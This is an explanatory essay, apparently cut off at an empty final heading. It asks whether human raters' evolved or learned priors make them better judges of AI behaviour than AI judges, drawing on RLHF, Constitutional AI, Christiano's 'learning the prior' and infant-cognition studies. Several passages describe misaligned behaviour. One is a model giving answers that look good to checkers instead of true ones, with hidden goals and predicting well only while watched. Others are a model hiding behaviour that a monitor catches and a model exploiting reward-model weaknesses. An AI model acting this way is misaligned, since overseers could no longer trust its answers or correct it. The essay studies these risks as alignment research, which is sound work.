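# Do evolved human priors make human judgment a better oversight signal than model judgment?

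## What is an oversight signal, and what is a prior?

An oversight signal is a judgment of an AI system's behaviour that someone uses to train, evaluate or monitor the system. A person or another AI model can make the judgment, by rating an answer or picking the better of two. Developers use both, and researchers disagree about how far models can replace people. In statistics, a prior is what a learner expects before it sees the data. People bring priors about objects, other minds and right conduct to new situations. One argument for keeping human judges is that these priors come from evolution and still work in situations that no training set covers.

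Most oversight signals in use still depend on people at some stage. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe human judgments throughout the process in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute: people curate training data, state preferences between outputs, audit finished systems and monitor them in use.

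### How a judgment gets into a model

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then train it to imitate good answers written by people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that imitation is not enough, because qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to copy, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore collect comparisons, and the standard way to train a model on them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

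An oversight signal begins with a rater who reads two answers to the same question and picks one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of judgments by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa as the president as of its last update, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The rater prefers the second answer.

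From many such choices developers fit a reward model, which predicts the score that a new answer would get. They usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach one that produces a single number. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(\text{rater prefers A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

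Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of three gives about 95. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself.

Then the language model produces answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The quantity it maximises is

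$$\text{expected reward} - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this stage, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart their answers lie, and $\tau$ sets how much that distance costs. Without the penalty the model may drift a long way and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model on the comparisons directly.

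People don't read most of the answers that the reward model scores, so the language model is trained on an extrapolation from the comparisons that people did make, typically tens of thousands of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". The labels also don't record why a rater chose an answer. The Ramaphosa answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the rater may have preferred it for any of these qualities.

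### Where an AI judge replaces the rater

An AI judge is a model that rates another model's outputs or actions. In training, it can replace the human rater and choose between the two answers, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed an influential version at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why, and they wanted to build it without any human labels of harm. Instead, they wrote a "constitution" of about ten principles in ordinary language.

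They began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. The model wrote a reply, critiqued it under a randomly drawn principle, and revised it, sometimes several times. The team trained the model on the revisions. Next they had it generate two answers to each prompt and asked an AI judge, in a multiple-choice question, which was better according to one of the principles. They trained a reward model on a mixture of the judge's choices for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. The evidence that AI feedback had worked came from human crowd workers, who compared the finished assistants and preferred the one trained this way to those trained on human labels of harm.

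AI feedback has spread partly because it is cheaper. Liu and colleagues report that it can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at a much lower price, though many systems keep some human supervision as an anchor. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats the same economic shift as a reason to doubt that human feedback will keep working as a corrective. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new and much longer constitution and explained that Claude uses it to make training data, including rankings of possible responses, that can be used to train later versions of Claude.

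For some tasks, a developer needs neither human nor AI judges, because a program can run code against tests or check the answer to a sum. But such checks measure quality only narrowly. The choice between human and AI judges arises for what they leave out, which includes helpfulness, safety and tone.

### Judgments that measure or guard

Evaluation uses judgments to find out what a model is like, and the format may be the same as in training. For example, two models answer the same prompt, a person or an AI judge picks the better answer, and the models are ranked by their wins. The result is less informative if the model has already been trained on the test. In the 2026 system card (a safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that, except where marked, its alignment evaluations share no tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs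 with training. The card also gives an idea of how people and models currently divide the work. Experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand, in addition to extensive model-assisted review and the generation of tens of thousands of test transcripts.

Monitoring means judging a system's actions while it is in use, so that someone can step in before an action does damage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, gives a reason to be cautious about training on what a monitor catches: the system might learn to hide the bad behaviour and keep doing it. Training creates optimisation pressure, which pushes a model towards whatever its judge rewards, including the judge's mistakes. Evaluation doesn't create this pressure, so a mistake there produces a wrong result but doesn't teach the model anything.

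### What a prior does

A reward model has to generalize from a limited set of comparisons to answers that nobody compared, and the comparisons alone don't determine how it does so. This follows from Bayes' rule, under which confidence in a hypothesis after seeing data is proportional to the confidence beforehand (the prior) times the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data (the likelihood).

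Suppose a learner sees twenty comparisons, and in each one the rater chose an answer that was both correct and longer. Hypothesis C is that raters pick the correct answer nine times in ten. Hypothesis L is that they pick the longer answer nine times in ten. The twenty choices have the same probability under both hypotheses, $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent, so the likelihoods cancel and the data don't change the learner's confidence in either hypothesis. In the next pair, the correct answer is short and the wrong one is long. A learner that began 90 per cent confident in C predicts that the rater will choose the correct answer with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. A learner that began 20 per cent confident in C has seen the same data but puts that probability at $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$, so it expects the rater to choose the wrong answer.

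If the rater chooses the short correct answer in just two such pairs, the sceptical learner's confidence in C rises from 20 to about 95 per cent. The prior matters most when the data don't separate the hypotheses, and nothing in a training set shows that it lacks the cases that would separate them.

A neural network's prior is implicit rather than a written list of hypotheses with probabilities. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains the term, in the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's usage, as roughly what the model "expects to see" in advance. Beth Barnes gives the standard illustration in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a post explaining Christiano's proposal for using human priors in training. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled dog photographs happens to stand on snow. One possible rule is that huskies are big fluffy dogs resembling wolves. Another is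 that a picture with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. Both fit the labels perfectly, and nothing in the design of a typical network favours the rule about the dog. A network that learns the white-ground rule will misclassify a husky on grass. A person would find that rule absurd, even without knowing what a husky looks like, because people expect a breed's name to refer to the animal.

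*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a paper on explaining the predictions of classifiers, describes an earlier, real experiment with the animals reversed. Researchers trained a classifier on 20 hand-picked photographs in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. The researchers intended to build a bad classifier, so the result doesn't show how often networks make this kind of mistake.

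The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and only 12 mentioned the snow as something it might be using. After the researchers displayed the parts of each image that had driven the prediction, 25 students mentioned the snow, and only three still trusted the classifier. Most students rejected the rule once they could see it, but fewer than half had suspected it from the outputs alone. A rater comparing two answers usually sees only the outputs.

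The husky case also doesn't show where the human expectation comes from. An adult has seen thousands of animals against all sorts of backgrounds, and has learned from parents and picture books how names for animals work. The term "human prior" covers all such expectations that people bring to a new case, whether evolved, learned or cultural. Showing how much of the prior evolved requires separate evidence.

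### Out of distribution, for a model and for a person

A case is out of distribution when it is unlike the cases from which a judge learned, or in which its abilities formed. For the network, the husky on grass is such a case. Ordinary testing rarely exposes the problem, because developers tend to draw their test cases from the same collection as their training cases. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94.0 per cent on held-out posts from the same newsgroups, but only 57.3 per cent, not far above chance, on web pages about the same two subjects. The posts contained clues, such as author names and header text, that meant nothing elsewhere. After people removed many of these clues from the training data, a retrained version scored lower on the posts (88.6 per cent) but higher on the web pages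 (69.0 per cent). Choosing by test score would therefore have favoured the classifier that did worse on the web pages, even though people's sense of which clues were relevant had led to a better one.

Training the language model also produces cases that are unfamiliar to the reward model. As the language model is adjusted to score higher, it starts to give answers that were rare or absent among those the raters compared. Liu and colleagues stress that a reward model's accuracy on the original comparisons does not guarantee its accuracy on these new answers.

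People have a distribution too, because human abilities formed over evolutionary history and then over a single life in a particular culture. A husky on grass is not unusual within that distribution. Barnes observes that human beings are very well adapted to processing images, but that it is much less clear how anyone could help a person follow instructions about how proteins fold. Shah and colleagues credit AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures, with an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. A case can therefore be strange to a model and familiar to a person, or the reverse, or strange to both. The argument from evolved priors needs cases that are strange to the model and familiar to the person, so it is not enough to show that a case is new to the model.

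### Accuracy and authority

Asking which judge is better combines two questions, one of which is about accuracy. Some facts, such as who holds the presidency of South Africa, do not depend on what any rater thinks. Researchers can fix the answer in advance as a reference label, which they count as correct when they score judges, and see whether people or AI judges match it more often. A person's approval carries no special weight in this comparison. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), "human approval does not indicate correctness" on research tasks that are hard to supervise.

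How much an assistant should hedge when it names the president is a different kind of question, because the answer depends on what people want. If users want only the name, an AI judge that gives high marks to hedging is wrong for that reason alone, and no reference label takes precedence over what they want. The issue here is who has the authority to decide. An AI judge might predict what users want better than a human stranger could, but the users could still correct its prediction.

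Raters do not automatically gain authority by supplying ratings. Liu and colleagues ask whether a reward model should estimate the average preference, a subgroup's preference, each individual user's preference or some robust compromise. We cannot settle that choice by collecting more comparisons. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a matter of governance for much the same reason: a system may be aligned enough for some people and not for others, to someone's detriment. Voudouris and colleagues also list contested values and the difficulty of checking work beyond the checker's expertise as separate bottlenecks in human supervision.

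Constitutional AI separates accuracy from authority in practice. The AI judge decided which answer fitted a principle better, while people decided what the principles were. Bai and colleagues conceded that they had chosen their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redo the work. Anthropic now calls its constitution "the final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave. The division between human and model roles is still not complete, since *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors.

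Most rater judgments mix fact and preference, as the choice of the Ramaphosa answer probably did. An evolved prior could make people more accurate about the factual part in certain kinds of cases. People would have authority over how an assistant should treat them even without such a prior.

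## Why might human judgment extend to new cases better?

Paul Christiano argued in 2020 that a neural network's implicit prior is a safety problem as well as a source of ordinary errors. He proposed a way to make a model generalize from its data as a person would.

### What can go wrong with a network's own prior

Christiano was worried about questions whose answers nobody can check. Suppose two models answer every checkable question correctly. One gives its best estimate of the truth, and the other gives whichever answer would look best to the people checking. Their answers usually match on checkable questions, but they may differ on whether a complicated plan will cause harm twenty years from now. The developer can't tell from the training examples which kind of model training has produced.

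Mistakes in the training data make this worse. Barnes explained in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, that a model that reasons about the labelling process can predict the labellers' mistakes, while an honest model of the world gets those labels wrong. If each model gives 98 per cent probability to the label it expects, each predictable mistake multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by 0.98/0.02, or 49. Five mistakes of the same kind multiply the odds by $49^5$, about 280 million. Only a very strong prior in favour of honesty could outweigh that. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because neither model can predict them.

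Christiano also gave a more abstract version of the argument. A universal prior gives some weight to every computable way of predicting. If $P$ is universal, then for any computable prior $Q$ there is a positive constant $c$ such that $P(x) > c\,Q(x)$ for all data $x$. Any two universal priors therefore reach the same conclusions given enough data, though they can differ a great deal when data is limited. Christiano imagined a clumsy programming language in which every character must appear ten times in a row. A learner that favours short programs in this language may do best by first finding an interpreter for a better language, then writing the rest of its program in that language.

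Christiano thought that the best predictor found by training a network might itself be a reasoner with a better prior than the network's own. Such a reasoner could have goals unrelated to prediction and might predict well only while someone is checking. He proposed giving the system a good prior from the start, so that such a reasoner would have no advantage. He admitted that it was unclear how serious the problem would be in practice.

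### Letting people do the generalizing

In Christiano's example, the labelled data $D$ are forecasting questions from the last few years with their outcomes, and the new cases $D^*$ are questions about the years ahead. If both sets are small, machine learning isn't necessary, because a person can learn from the old questions and forecast the new ones.

If $D^*$ is too large for that, people can forecast a random sample of it, and a network can learn to predict what they would say about the rest. The extrapolation from past to future then comes from human beliefs. The network only has to predict answers for the same kind of cases it was trained on, which networks do well.

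A network still produces most of the answers, but random sampling removes the shift between old cases and new ones. However, it guarantees only good average performance. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and the network then answers 10,000 more, with a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic answer each time. The network has about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophe on the labelled cases, and about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one afterwards. Christiano accepted this limit and thought developers would need other methods for rare failures.

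In ordinary RLHF, the reward model extends human comparisons to new cases using its own prior. Replacing an AI judge with a human rater changes only the comparisons the reward model learns from. To benefit from the human prior, a developer has to have people judge either the new cases or the rule that a model will apply to them.

### Searching for a rule that people find plausible

The full scheme, known as learning the prior, is for a $D$ so large that no one could read it. It looks for a text $z$ that condenses what a person would have learned from the data. For forecasting, $z$ might contain methods for extending trends, background assumptions and estimates of important quantities, with their uncertainty. The best text is

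$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)\Big]$$

Here $P_H(z)$ is the probability a person assigns to $z$ before seeing the data, and $P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$ is the probability a person who takes $z$ as true assigns to the correct label $y_i$ for case $x_i$. The sum covers every case in $D$, but each term concerns only one, so nobody has to think about the whole dataset at once. The expression is the logarithm of prior times likelihood, so maximising it picks the text that the person would find most probable after updating on all of $D$.

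Barnes restated the scheme in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. The new name refers to imitating how people generalize. In the husky case, $z$ is a guidebook for telling breeds apart. The labellers know what dogs are but not what the breeds look like. They compare draft guidebooks for plausibility and use them to label photographs from $D$. Models learn to predict both kinds of judgment, so the search can cover far more guidebooks than people could read. Labellers then use the winning guidebook to label a sample of the new photographs, and a final model learns to imitate them on the rest.

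Suppose $D$ contains 200 photographs (the numbers in this example are invented). People give a prior probability of one in 100 to a guidebook that describes huskies as big, fluffy, wolf-like dogs, and one in 100,000 to a guidebook that identifies them by snow. The table gives natural logarithms, and a higher total is better.

| Guidebook | Probability labellers give to each correct label | Log prior | Log fit to $D$ | Total |
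|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf-like dog | 95% | −4.6 | −10.3 | −14.9 |
| Snow | 95% | −11.5 | −10.3 | −21.8 |
| Wolf-like dog, hard to apply | 90% | −4.6 | −21.1 | −25.7 |

When both guidebooks fit equally well, the human prior favours the one that describes the dog, and a husky on grass gets the right label. But if labellers find that description slightly harder to use, and give each correct label a probability of 90 per cent instead of 95, the snow guidebook is chosen even though it was a thousand times less plausible to begin with. This could easily happen, because snow is easy to spot and the look of a breed is hard to describe. Barnes concedes that labellers might learn more from a few examples than from a description, and suggests adding diagrams.

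### Can anyone judge the whole rule?

A guidebook to dog breeds might run to a few pages, but a text containing everything a large network has learned would be far too long to read, and much of it may be hard to put into words. Barnes therefore considers letting $z$ be a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. She compares this to helping a blind person label photographs. Working from text alone, they would have to calculate edges pixel by pixel, but they could do the job if given a network with parts marked as detectors for floppy ears and fluffy coats.

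However, the notes would have to be true. If someone marked the snow detector as a husky detector, the labels on $D$ would be just as good. Barnes hopes that people would notice that the supposed husky detector responds to snow and takes no input from ears, tail or coat, and would give that network a low prior. This depends on the same kind of inspection that helped the students in the wolf-and-husky experiment.

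Even a text made up of simple statements may be hard to score as a whole. Geoffrey Irving's *Learning the smooth prior* considers several near-copies of the sentence about huskies looking like wolves, together with the statement that tomatoes are usually red. If each statement has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all the husky sentences are true is still about 0.9, because they mean nearly the same thing. Adding the unrelated tomato statement lowers it to about 0.8. A large model could generate a huge number of statements that move gradually from one subject to another, and people would have no obvious way to work out how they all depend on each other.

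People normally cope by considering a few statements at a time. Irving asks whether judgments about small groups could be enough to fix the probability of the whole, and in general they are not. For example, three statements about the roll of a four-sided die might be that it shows 1 or 2, that it shows 1 or 3, and that it shows 1 or 4. Each has probability one half, any two are both true with probability one quarter, and all three are true with probability one quarter. If the third statement is changed to "it shows 2 or 3", each statement and each pair has the same probability as before, but all three can no longer be true at once. A person who checked the statements singly and in pairs would miss the contradiction.

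Rohin Shah suggested to Irving that two AI systems could debate the probability of $z$, repeatedly halving the text until they disagreed about a single sentence, which a person could judge. Irving replied that nobody had shown how a person could judge that last step, because the probability of the sentence may depend on everything else in the text. He still hoped that small groups would be a good enough approximation if developers understood where it fails and left a margin for error. He also thought $z$ would probably end up as the weights of a network, in which case people would be judging something close to the black box that the scheme was meant to replace.

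The search for a "guidebook" faces a similar difficulty, because an instruction to copy the answers of a large neural network would fit the training data extremely well. People would have to give that instruction a low prior and find a readable alternative that fits about as well. Barnes said on the AXRP podcast that it was unclear how to represent the options so that such an alternative would score higher. She did not think anyone had a version of the scheme that seemed likely to work.

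These objections are serious for the full scheme, but they don't affect the simpler method of having people label a sample of new cases. That method needs only people who can judge those cases. It can't be used when no one has the knowledge to judge them, which is the situation the full scheme was designed for.

### Is the human prior good, and is there only one?

In a comment on Barnes's post, the researcher Richard Ngo objected that people are very bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, which he called the main reason we need science. Barnes replied that science mostly supplies data, and that scientists still need a prior to choose simple and elegant theories from the infinitely many that fit any set of results. She added that people have no better prior to use than the best one they can reach with AI assistance, and that they could adopt the network's prior if they judged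 it superior.

This reply doesn't answer the complaint about accuracy. Perhaps people have to start from their own judgment, but it can still be worse than a model's on a particular kind of case. To adopt the network's prior where it is better, people also have to recognise those cases, and someone with a poor prior may be poor at that too.

Barnes told AXRP that people might not even agree on what improves a moral judgment. Many would say that more time and information help, while others might put more value on deciding by faith and protecting that faith from argument. The $H$ in the formula stands for "a human", so if labellers from two traditions score the same guidebook differently, the scheme will return a different $z^*$ for each tradition.

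In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this dependence on particular people is a reason to want human-like generalization. One of his examples is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no objectively correct way to extend existing moral practice to that case, but people may still want it extended by their own methods of reflection. This argument is about whose judgment has authority, and it does not assume that people are more accurate than a model. Carlsmith grants that different people would extend the same values differently, so a developer would still have to decide whose way to follow.

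### The statistical case against copying people

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) makes a more general objection. It calls alignment "empirical" when its target is observed human behaviour, as in RLHF, and "prescriptive" when its target comes from principles stated in advance. It argues against using empirical alignment during training because this builds the faults of the observations into the model, where they are hard to separate from everything else the model has learned.

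Many of those faults don't shrink as the sample grows. The people who agree to rate answers may differ from those who will use the system. Raters may also tend to agree with whatever they see, or to favour the first or last option. Even a million ratings collected this way will give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Preferences may also change in response to the models trained on them, for instance if people come to judge later answers by the standard of earlier ones.

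People often choose A over B, B over C and C over A, although they agree on reflection that preferences should not be circular. The Bradley–Terry formula can't represent circular preferences, because it gives each answer a single score. If raters choose the favoured answer in each pair 70 per cent of the time, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the reward model predicts an even split for every pair. Rodemann and colleagues would instead have developers build in the principle people endorse, that preferences should not be circular.

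They illustrate their case with two methods of choosing each next word from the probabilities produced by GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The method called DoubleExp scored higher on a measure of resemblance to human writing, by 87.2 to 82.8, while the other, contrastive search, scored higher on a measure based on coherence and variety, by 89.7 to 82.2. Human evaluators agreed with the second measure, with 66 per cent preferring contrastive search for coherence and 59 per cent for fluency. This is evidence against treating what people write as the standard of good writing, but not against relying on human approval, since human approval was used to decide between the two measures.

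Rodemann and colleagues also cite AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without any records of human games and became stronger than the version that had learned from them. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can discover that a move works even if humans wouldn't play it. The argument from human priors concerns cases where no comparable rule determines success.

Their alternative still uses human judgment, but applies it to principles. Christiano's scheme is similar in that people assess a general rule before anyone applies it. The intransitive choices give some support to both proposals, but neither proposal gives a reason to trust a rater's unaided choice between two answers.

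### Might a model extend its data well enough without this?

In Barnes's example, the network knows about dogs only from its labelled photographs. A reward model, by contrast, usually starts as a language model trained on a huge amount of human writing, so its prior already contains much of what people expect. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that this early training probably gives models human-like concepts of honesty and harmlessness before anyone trains them to behave well, though he notes that knowing a concept is different from being motivated by it.

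Carlsmith's larger point is that a model doesn't have to generalize like a person everywhere. Image classifiers misclassify specially altered pictures that would not fool a person, but they can still be reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike their training data. Similarly, a model with somewhat alien motives could be safe if it refused dangerous actions in the situations it actually encountered. He does not find this very reassuring. He says that alien motives make a model's behaviour in new situations harder to predict, and that relying on them in systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

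Shah raised a different doubt about whether the scheme is necessary. Developers need a way to stop a model from pursuing hidden goals while giving the answers that training rewards, and he thought that any method that did this might also remove the danger from a bad prior. The scheme would not do this by itself. Training a model to answer as people would gives it an incentive to generalize as they do, but the model could still have some other goal and give human-like answers only while they served it.

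### What the evidence would have to show

The argument depends on factual premises that theory can't establish. People and current models must differ in how they extend what they know to new cases, or replacing one with the other would change nothing. People must also be right more often when the two disagree on a factual question, and that comparison has to use cases unlike those the model learned from.

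People must also be able to use their expectations in the task they are given, where they often see only a model's outputs and not the rule that produced them. For questions of value, the evidence has to show how much people agree about new cases.

Human priors have to be good for the argument to work, but they don't have to be evolved. A learned expectation about animals can lead someone to reject the snow rule as readily as an inborn one. If natural selection removed expectations that led our ancestors badly wrong, evolution could help explain why people are reliable about some things, and it could also explain why they are unreliable about others. Rodemann and colleagues cite a strong view in the study of evolution and knowledge that human cognition is overfitted to the parts of nature that were useful to us. If that is right, people may have good instincts about falling rocks and angry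 neighbours but no reliable instincts about proteins.

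## Which human priors are evolved, and can models acquire them?

The core knowledge hypothesis, the best-known account of what people understand before anyone teaches them, holds that infants start with a few specialised systems for making sense of the world. *Core knowledge* (Spelke and Kinzler, 2007) names four, for objects, actions, number and space, and suggests a possible fifth for social partners. *Precis of What Babies Know*, Spelke's summary of her 2022 book, describes at least six, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Each system covers only part of one subject. Young infants expect a solid object to go on existing and to move when something hits it, but have no consistent expectations about shadows or piles of sand.

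### Testing what infants expect

Infants can't answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look at things and assume that they look longer at what surprises them. In 1985, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until the babies lost interest. They then put a box behind it. In one event the screen swung up, hid the box and stopped where the box would block it. In the other it swung all the way over, through the space where the box should have been. The babies had already lost interest in the full swing, but they looked at it longer than at the shorter one, which suggests that they expected the hidden box to still be there and to stop the screen.

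Rivera, Wakeley and Langer argued in 1999 that infants might instead prefer the full swing because it contains more movement. The case for early object knowledge therefore depends on many experiments with different displays, which no single visual preference is likely to explain. Spelke (1994) proposed a strict standard, under which a creature knows something about its surroundings if it systematically uses that knowledge to infer what it can't perceive. She concluded that infants appear to meet this standard for objects, people, number and space by three months.

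Knowledge that appears this early could still be learned, since a three-month-old has been watching the world for hundreds of hours. Kinzler and Spelke (2007) argue for an evolutionary origin in *Core systems in human cognition*, citing similar abilities in other primates and in people from very different cultures. Experiments on chicks test this more directly, because researchers can control what a chick experiences from hatching. Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011) raised chicks with a small object they treated as a companion, and got them used to following it behind screens. The researchers then hid the object and offered two new screens, only one of which had the right height, width or slant to conceal it. The chicks consistently went to that screen, even those that had never been able to touch the object. So evolution can produce a brain that reasons about hidden objects after very little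 experience, though this doesn't prove that it did so in humans.

### Early moral preferences

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported in 2007 that infants also prefer those who help others. The infants watched a wooden character with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up from below, and a third pushed it back down. When an experimenter held out the helper and the hinderer, 26 of 28 infants reached for the helper.

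Attempts to repeat the finding had mixed results. ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together, later set up its own replication project. Its project description lists two earlier successes, one by the original laboratory and one by an independent laboratory, and three failures by other teams. For the ManyBabies report, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca and colleagues (2025) tested 1,018 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months in 37 laboratories, and could use the data from 567. Of the infants who saw the social version, 49 per cent chose the helper. In a comparison version, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 56 per cent chose the one that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than the early studies suggested,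 develops later, or doesn't exist.

This is strong evidence against the original finding, because the sample was about twenty times larger and many laboratories took part. It covers only one procedure, and infants might still prefer helpers in another. But the hill experiment was the most widely cited demonstration that babies evaluate others, and without it there is much less reason to think that people are born with moral expectations the way they may be born with expectations about objects. Even if infants were shown to prefer helpers, that would do little to help a rater decide whether an assistant should refuse a borderline request.

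### When a prior stops fitting

Adults rely heavily on their expectations in unfamiliar situations. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how heavily in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, by building a simple game and then hiding its cues. Players had to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature, but nobody told them this. With ordinary graphics, they finished in 1.8 minutes on average. The researchers then redrew the game in several ways, without changing its structure or the shortest route to the door, and gave each version to a new group of 120 people.

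When plain coloured blocks replaced the key, the door and the other objects, the average time rose to 4.3 minutes, and only 42 of the 120 players reached the key before the door. The average was 7.7 minutes when decoy blocks covered the platforms, so that players couldn't tell where the real objects were, and 7.6 minutes when no two platforms or ladders looked alike. When the researchers removed all these cues together, players needed 20 minutes, died about 40 times instead of three, and moved almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay.

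The players' most useful expectations were that distinct things are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. These are very general, and closer to core knowledge than the idea that keys open doors, which people obviously learn. But all the players were adults, so the experiment can't show which of their expectations evolved.

One version made the cues misleading. The dangers looked like coins and ice cream, the ladder looked like fire, and the key and door looked like spikes and enemies. Players took 6.1 minutes to finish it, significantly longer than the version with blank blocks, so wrong priors slowed them more than having no information about the objects. If the researchers had asked the players beforehand which objects were safe, most would presumably have picked the ice cream, and a majority vote would have been wrong.

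Still, people whose expectations no longer fitted the game learned it in far fewer actions than a program that had no expectations. In a smaller game, players needed about 3,000 actions with normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar textures. A reinforcement-learning program that started without any knowledge of the world needed about four million in both cases, roughly 600 times as many as the players with unfamiliar textures. The new textures didn't slow the program because it had no prior knowledge for them to disrupt. Today's models start with a great deal of knowledge, so the comparison shows that having a prior helps, but it doesn't show that humans have an advantage over current AI.

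### Practice as a rival explanation

Good intuition may owe more to practice than to evolution. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied experts at work, tried to settle their disagreements in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that visible cues predict what happens next, and the person must have long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. Experienced nurses who notice an infection in a premature baby before the test results arrive meet both conditions. Stock pickers and people who forecast distant political events do not, though they may feel just as confident. Kahneman and Klein therefore warned against taking confidence as a sign of accuracy.

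Someone who rates AI answers for a living may be in the same position as the stock picker. A rater who chooses the more convincing of two answers rarely finds out whether it was right, so thousands of ratings may not improve the rater's judgment. By contrast, a model training on programming problems can get a test result after each of millions of attempts. If Kahneman and Klein are right, we should expect the model to develop better intuitions about code than the rater.

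Their account is compatible with evolved priors, because natural selection also depends on regularity and feedback, and objects behaved the same way for all our ancestors. Both explanations imply that a person's intuition will work in a new case only if the case follows the old rules. A husky on grass looks different from a husky on snow, but it still follows those rules because it is an animal with the same body. Dubey and colleagues' misleading game broke them, and intuition made the players slower.

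This seriously restricts the argument from evolved priors, because many of the new cases in AI oversight are new in the second way. For example, people have long experience of judging whether a speaker is lying, but the speaker always had a human face, a human voice and human reasons to lie.

### Can a network learn them from data?

If experience can produce good intuitions, a network might acquire human-like priors from the right kind of experience. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tried to give a video model something like a child's experience by training it on 472 hours of recordings from cameras that three young children had worn on their heads. The model learned by predicting hidden parts of the video. They then showed it pairs of clips, one physically possible and one impossible, and compared its prediction errors as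 a measure of surprise. This adapts the looking-time method for machines.

The model chose correctly 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. A model trained on over 1.7 million hours of mixed video scored 52 per cent, and two others scored 53 and 54. People get about 96 per cent of these clips right. Su and colleagues suggest that more video, child-like or not, will not be enough for current designs, and that models may also need to act, as a child does when it drops a cup and watches it fall.

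The experiment doesn't show that what the models lacked is innate. A child who is awake for ten hours a day sees 472 hours in about seven weeks, so the "child-like" data was a small fraction of what a child gets. The recordings also began when the children were six months old, and infants already have expectations about objects by that age. And these were fairly small video models from 2025, with no text about falling cups to learn from.

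A developer who already knows which prior a network should have can train that prior into it directly. McCoy and Griffiths did this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025). They expressed the prior as a procedure that generates artificial languages, which are sets of strings that follow a grammar. They had a network learn many of these languages, each from a small sample, and after each one they adjusted the network's starting weights so that it would learn the next language better. The final starting weights biased the network toward the kinds of grammar that the procedure tends to produce. The network could then learn new artificial languages from a few examples, much as a Bayesian learner with the same prior would. It could also learn from a large body of English speech addressed to children, which would be impractical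 for the Bayesian learner.

The procedure resembles evolution in that a slow outer process sets the starting point for fast learning within a single "lifetime". It shows that a network doesn't need an evolutionary history to get a strong prior. But someone has to write the recipe, which is feasible for grammars and perhaps for simple physics. Nobody has a recipe that generates the full range of moral situations along with the correct verdicts.

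### The ARC-AGI tests

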